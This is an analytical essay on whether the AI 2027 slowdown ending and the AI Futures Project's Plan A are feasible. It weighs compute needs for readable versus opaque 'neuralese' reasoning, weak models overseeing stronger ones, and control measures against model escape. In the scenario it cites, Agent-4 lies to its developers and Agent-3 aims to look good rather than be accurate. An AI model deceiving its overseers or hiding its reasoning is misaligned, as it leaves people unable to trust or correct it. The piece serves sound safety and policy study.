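| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200x | Safer-2 | probably |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | not given | earlier models in the chain | researchers can't be sure |

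A 20x speed-up means the company makes as much progress on algorithms in a week as it would in 20 weeks without AI. Safer-4 is superintelligent, and AIs wrote most of the tests and arguments for its safety.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors don't recommend this course. They wrote the ending to show how people might most plausibly stay in control after reaching such a bad position.

### Where the ending needs a superhuman readable model

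Safer-1 has to be very capable because OpenBrain is in a race. Its Chinese rival is two months behind when the slowdown begins and has caught up by December. Going from Safer-1 to Safer-3 takes about three months, which at 20x is five years of research at the ordinary pace. Weaker models would need longer to do the same work:

| Speed-up | Comparable model | Time for five years of research |
|---|---|---|
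| 20x | Safer-1 | 3 months |
| 4x | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 15 months |
| 3x | Agent-2 | 20 months |
| 1.7x | Anthropic's models in October 2026, going by METR's estimate | 3 years |

Only Safer-1 is fast enough for the race in the story. A superhuman coder that reasoned in text would not be, so the ending requires a more capable model than the superhuman coder that most of the compute estimates are for. The table also overstates how much the weaker models would speed up alignment research, because its speed-ups are for AI research in general. According to another footnote in the scenario, Agent-3 is worse at alignment than at making AI more capable, partly because alignment is harder to train for. The same is probably true of current models.

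Safer-2 instead has to understand a more capable model whose reasoning no person can follow. Agent-3 had already failed to do this with Agent-4. The story gives two reasons to expect Safer-2 to do better. Safer-2 is aligned, so it tries to give people an accurate picture, while Agent-3 mostly tried to look good. The team also has Agent-4's interpretability research. Both should help, but neither shows that a model can reliably follow the reasoning of a much stronger one.

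Extra time is less useful here than it is for Safer-1, because working for longer doesn't make a weak overseer a good one. The developers could use the time to make each model only slightly more capable than its overseer. OpenBrain doesn't have time for that while it is racing.

### The argument that nobody can build one

The October 2025 extrapolation, which put the requirement at 6.6×10^29 FLOP, was part of an argument against this ending:

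1. A superhuman coder that reasons in text needs a larger training run than anyone can do.
2. The first superhuman coder will therefore have another architecture, probably one that uses neuralese.
3. If people then decide to slow down, they will need a new architecture for Safer-1 and Safer-2 that is both transparent and capable enough.
4. Nobody has such an architecture or knows how its abilities would grow with compute.

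The claim about training runs is the weakest part. A run of 10^29 FLOP looks physically possible around 2030, and better algorithms may have reduced the requirement to about that level by then. In the ending, the US government also has OpenBrain take over most of its American competitors' compute, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50% and would make a large run easier. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a national project of this kind could do a run of 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That seems plausible. If the world's compute tripled in 2026, as it did in 2025, half of it would be about 24 million H100-equivalents. These could do 1.5×10^29 FLOP in 90 days at 8-bit precision, if OpenBrain could link them all and used them for nothing else.

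OpenBrain can't spare 90 days, which is probably why it reuses Agent-2's pretraining. The scenario's runs are all smaller than 10^29 FLOP. Agent-1 took 4×10^27 FLOP, and a model with Agent-4's architecture needs 4×10^28 to learn as much as a person could in ten lifetimes. Agent-2's run was presumably between those. So the scenario doesn't assume that an AI researcher that reasons in readable text needs 10^29 FLOP, though it does assume much faster algorithmic progress than the extrapolation does.

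The step from text to neuralese also assumes that an opaque model would need much less compute than a readable one. Most of the gains reported for looped models are modest, and nobody has published results for full neuralese at a large scale. If neuralese saves only 30% of the compute, a shortage that rules out a readable superhuman coder would probably rule out an opaque one too, at least for a while, and the slowdown would have no emergency to deal with. The objection that nobody knows how a new transparent architecture would scale applies equally to the opaque architecture on which the argument depends.

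The last two steps are stronger. If ordinary text reasoning can't reach the required level, removing the neuralese from an opaque model won't produce Safer-1. OpenBrain could ask the opaque model to help design a readable alternative, and in the story Agent-4 does help train Safer-1. That is risky because the company would be relying on a model it has just caught lying.

### Making do with less

The argument also assumes that only a superhuman model would suffice. There are four replies to this, all of which depend on how long the slowdown lasts.

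A weaker readable model might be enough if nobody is racing. A model that tripled the pace of research would do in 20 months what Safer-1 and Safer-2 do in three months, provided it was competent at alignment research. Current models are poor at research that nobody can quickly check, and more time only partly makes up for that.

Many copies of a weaker model might also replace a better one, though *AI 2027* gives some reason to doubt this. In its scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed, or 1.5 million coders. Progress speeds up only fourfold, because experiments take time and compute and because Agent-3 is poor at choosing which ones to run. These numbers come from a model rather than observation, but the reasoning is sound. Extra copies are most useful for work that people or tests can check easily,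 such as finding flaws in a proposed safety method.

Better algorithms could make it possible to train a superhuman readable model with a smaller run. This works best if research on algorithms continues during the slowdown, but many people who want a slowdown also want to stop that research.

Hardware would also improve during a long slowdown. Nesov projects that the largest pretraining run in 2028 will use 2×10^28 FLOP. If a slowdown began then, budgets stayed flat, and computing per dollar grew 1.4x a year, the largest affordable run would pass 10^29 FLOP after about five years and 6.6×10^29 after a little over ten. Even the pessimistic requirement could therefore be met about a decade into a slowdown, as long as the rules allow runs of that size.

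### Four combinations

Whether the ending works depends on whether developers will use enough compute to build a superhuman researcher that reasons in text and, separately, on whether people can still follow such a model's reasoning.

| | Reasoning stays readable | Reasoning becomes unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| **Requirement within feasible runs** | The ending can work | It fails at Safer-1 |
| **Requirement beyond feasible runs** | It fails in a race but might work in a long slowdown | It fails |

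If the run is feasible and the reasoning stays readable, the developers can build Safer-1, and compute is no longer the obstacle. The rest of the ending still depends on whether reading a misaligned model's thoughts shows the developers how to train an aligned one and whether Safer-2 can oversee Safer-3, and neither is certain.

If the run is feasible but people can't follow the resulting model's reasoning, the developers have something close to Agent-4 again. GPT-6 Astra suggests that a model may still write out its long reasoning but not its shortest thoughts. Researchers could learn a lot from the written part, but they could no longer assume that Safer-1 is unable to plot. They would need other safeguards, or would have to settle for a smaller model that writes out more of its reasoning.

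If a superhuman model that reasons in text requires more compute than any feasible training run can provide, developers will be left with readable models that are useful but not superhuman. Their alignment research would be too slow for the three months OpenBrain has. With ten years and no race, these models might be enough to make real progress on alignment, though a readable model would still have to oversee the first opaque model stronger than itself.

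If the requirement cannot be met and the AI's reasoning is no longer readable, no part of the plan works. Developers would have to rely on interpretability, rely on physical and computer security, or not build such systems.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its own proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. Under Plan A, the US and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, which arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The plan's term for this is a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). The *AI 2040* announcement describes Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

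Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, contributed some of the text and explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. They use customer records and searches for large data centres to find existing chips, then move them to licensed sites that each side can inspect. The team estimates this would account for 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

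AI development then continues under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, when models are about as good as the best human experts. Very large numbers of these models work on alignment until about 2040, when the governments are confident enough to give aligned AIs control over matters such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon after in the story, though Alexander says it could be delayed until 2100 if the AIs advised that.

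*Executive summary* (2026), a short digest of Plan A, gives the authors' two main reasons for preferring it to Plan S, an almost complete pause with no end date. A permanent pause would probably collapse within years or decades, and the longer it lasted, the more likely a secret project would be to succeed.

### What Plan A assumes about readability and compute

Plan A expects developers to keep reasoning readable. Alexander argues that without a race, developers have no reason to rush towards unreadable chains of thought, so people can monitor their models' reasoning "carefully and successfully". This is a good answer to the worry that competition will drive companies to neuralese, but it is less convincing for Astra, whose reasoning may have become harder to monitor just because the model was more capable.

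Readable reasoning is only one of several safeguards. The models run in guarded data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the models do. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, also mentions adversarial teams that continuously test the defences. If chains of thought became unreadable, these measures might still stop a model from escaping, but they would be less useful for telling whether its alignment research was honest. The plan relies on that research for everything after 2035.

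Plan A's ceiling is on what models can do rather than on training FLOP, so the plan doesn't require a run of 10^29 FLOP. It may well lead to one, because it gets most of its progress from more compute. It also holds back research on algorithms, so the compute needed for an expert-level model falls more slowly.

Plan A would have plenty of chips for a run of 10^29 FLOP. *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026), a generally favourable review, quotes a limit of 4x a year on the growth of compute and a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in the US in 2032. A 90-day run of 10^29 FLOP at 8-bit precision would use 0.3% of that capacity, and a run of the extrapolated 6.6×10^29 FLOP would use about 2%. A run of 2.4×10^31 FLOP, the estimate for reaching the superhuman coder with early-2025 algorithms, would need about three quarters of the capacity.

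The 5 billion figure is doubtful. Providing that much compute with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs would take roughly 1,900 GW, more than the 1,340 GW that *AI 2027* gives for total US generating capacity. Plan A expects better chips and an industrial boom driven by AI and robots, with US output growing by about 80% a year from 2033. Even without the boom, the 50 GW forecast for the US in 2030 would be enough for a run of 10^29 FLOP.

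Very large training runs would also produce deeper models. If depth keeps growing as the 1/8 power of training compute, an ordinary transformer trained with 10^31 FLOP would be about three times as deep as one trained with Astra's compute. Plan A's preference for compute over new algorithms therefore gives some protection against exotic architectures but also allows more hidden reasoning in ordinary ones.

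### The odds and the objections

Kokotajlo's team doesn't expect its plan, Plan A, to happen. Rodriguez and Cox's interview summary gives odds of 5 to 20% for Plan A or something like it. Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* puts the odds at 3 to 15%, and gives 25 to 50% for Plan D, the most likely path. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments follow Plan A.

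Many of the objections to Plan A are political. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz lists the most common ones, including that America would never agree, that China would never agree, and that controls on computing would lead to an authoritarian state. A reader of the announcement thinks the US government would simply take over the AI companies if it came to believe in superintelligence. Plan A's proponents think China would have good reasons to sign, since it is behind and the deal would turn a likely loss into a tie.

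Another worry is that a secret project could train AI on chips that inspectors missed. If China had 10% of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2026, and inspectors missed 1.5% of China's share, about 75,000 would stay hidden. In 90 days at 8-bit precision, they could do almost 5×10^26 FLOP, which is half the compute used to train Astra and about 1/200 of 10^29. If algorithms kept improving 3x a year, in about five years the hidden chips could match what 10^29 FLOP would achieve today. At 1.5x a year, it would take 13 years. Alexander reports an estimate that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. By this rough calculation, that is plausible only if the plan slows algorithmic progress.

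*Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the analysis could be much better. Ordinary computers are a smaller concern. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites the plan's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement debate algorithms that would need very little compute. One critic expects researchers to find such an algorithm eventually and wants legal limits on publishing AI research. Plan A would instead require companies to disclose everything except the models' weights. Another commenter replies that secrecy wouldn't save the deal, because if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret. In a discussion of Mowshowitz's post, a commenter argues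 that new architectures have rarely brought large jumps in efficiency at far less than frontier compute. That is true so far, but five years of research by expert-level AIs might change it.

### How a limit on compute could favour opaque models

Plan A would allow large training runs under supervision. Other proposals would limit the FLOP in a run or the supply of chips. Such limits would delay dangerous systems, because developers could no longer get more capable models just by using more compute. The limits would probably slow research on algorithms too. A commenter on the announcement thinks that restricting the supply of compute, while letting research on algorithms continue, could gain 15 to 30 years.

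The drawback is that a limit might stop the large readable model but not a cheaper opaque one. Suppose that an opaque design needs k times less compute than a text-reasoning one to reach the same level, and that effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. Developers can then build the opaque model earlier by

ln(k) / ln(g) years

| Growth of effective compute | Opaque model needs 1.3 times less | Opaque model needs 10 times less |
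|---|---|---|
| Runs grow 4x a year, algorithms improve 3x | 6 weeks | 11 months |
| Runs capped, algorithms improve 3x | 3 months | 2 years |
| Runs capped, algorithms improve 1.5x | 8 months | 6 years |

A cap delays both the superhuman model that reasons in text and the opaque one that reasons in neuralese, but it lengthens the period in which only the opaque one is possible. This hardly matters if neuralese saves little compute. If it saves a factor of ten, a cap that also slows algorithmic progress could leave developers to choose for six years between an opaque superhuman model and none at all, which would put great strain on any agreement.

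A cap on training runs may not favour opaque models. Neuralese makes pretraining less efficient, so developers have a reason to avoid it when training compute is scarce. The cap also leaves them free to use as much compute as they like to run the finished model, so a text-reasoning model can make up for its smaller size by writing more. A limit on the total number of chips would instead make hidden reasoning more attractive, because every written token uses some of the scarce capacity.

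Governments could reduce the problem by regulating model design as well as the amount of compute. For example, they might allow larger runs for models that meet a readability standard. To do this, they would need to know what companies are building, which is currently hard for outsiders to find out, as Astra shows. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues for Plan A's disclosure rules because they would let people learn which methods are dangerous and stop using them.

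Allowing more compute has its own danger, raised by Tom Davidson and quoted in the review. If the deal collapsed after years of building data centres, the race to superintelligence would restart with far more hardware and could go much faster. The reviewer is less worried because researchers would by then know more about alignment. Much of that knowledge would have to come from the expert-level models, so Davidson's concern is more serious if people can't tell whether the models' research is honest.
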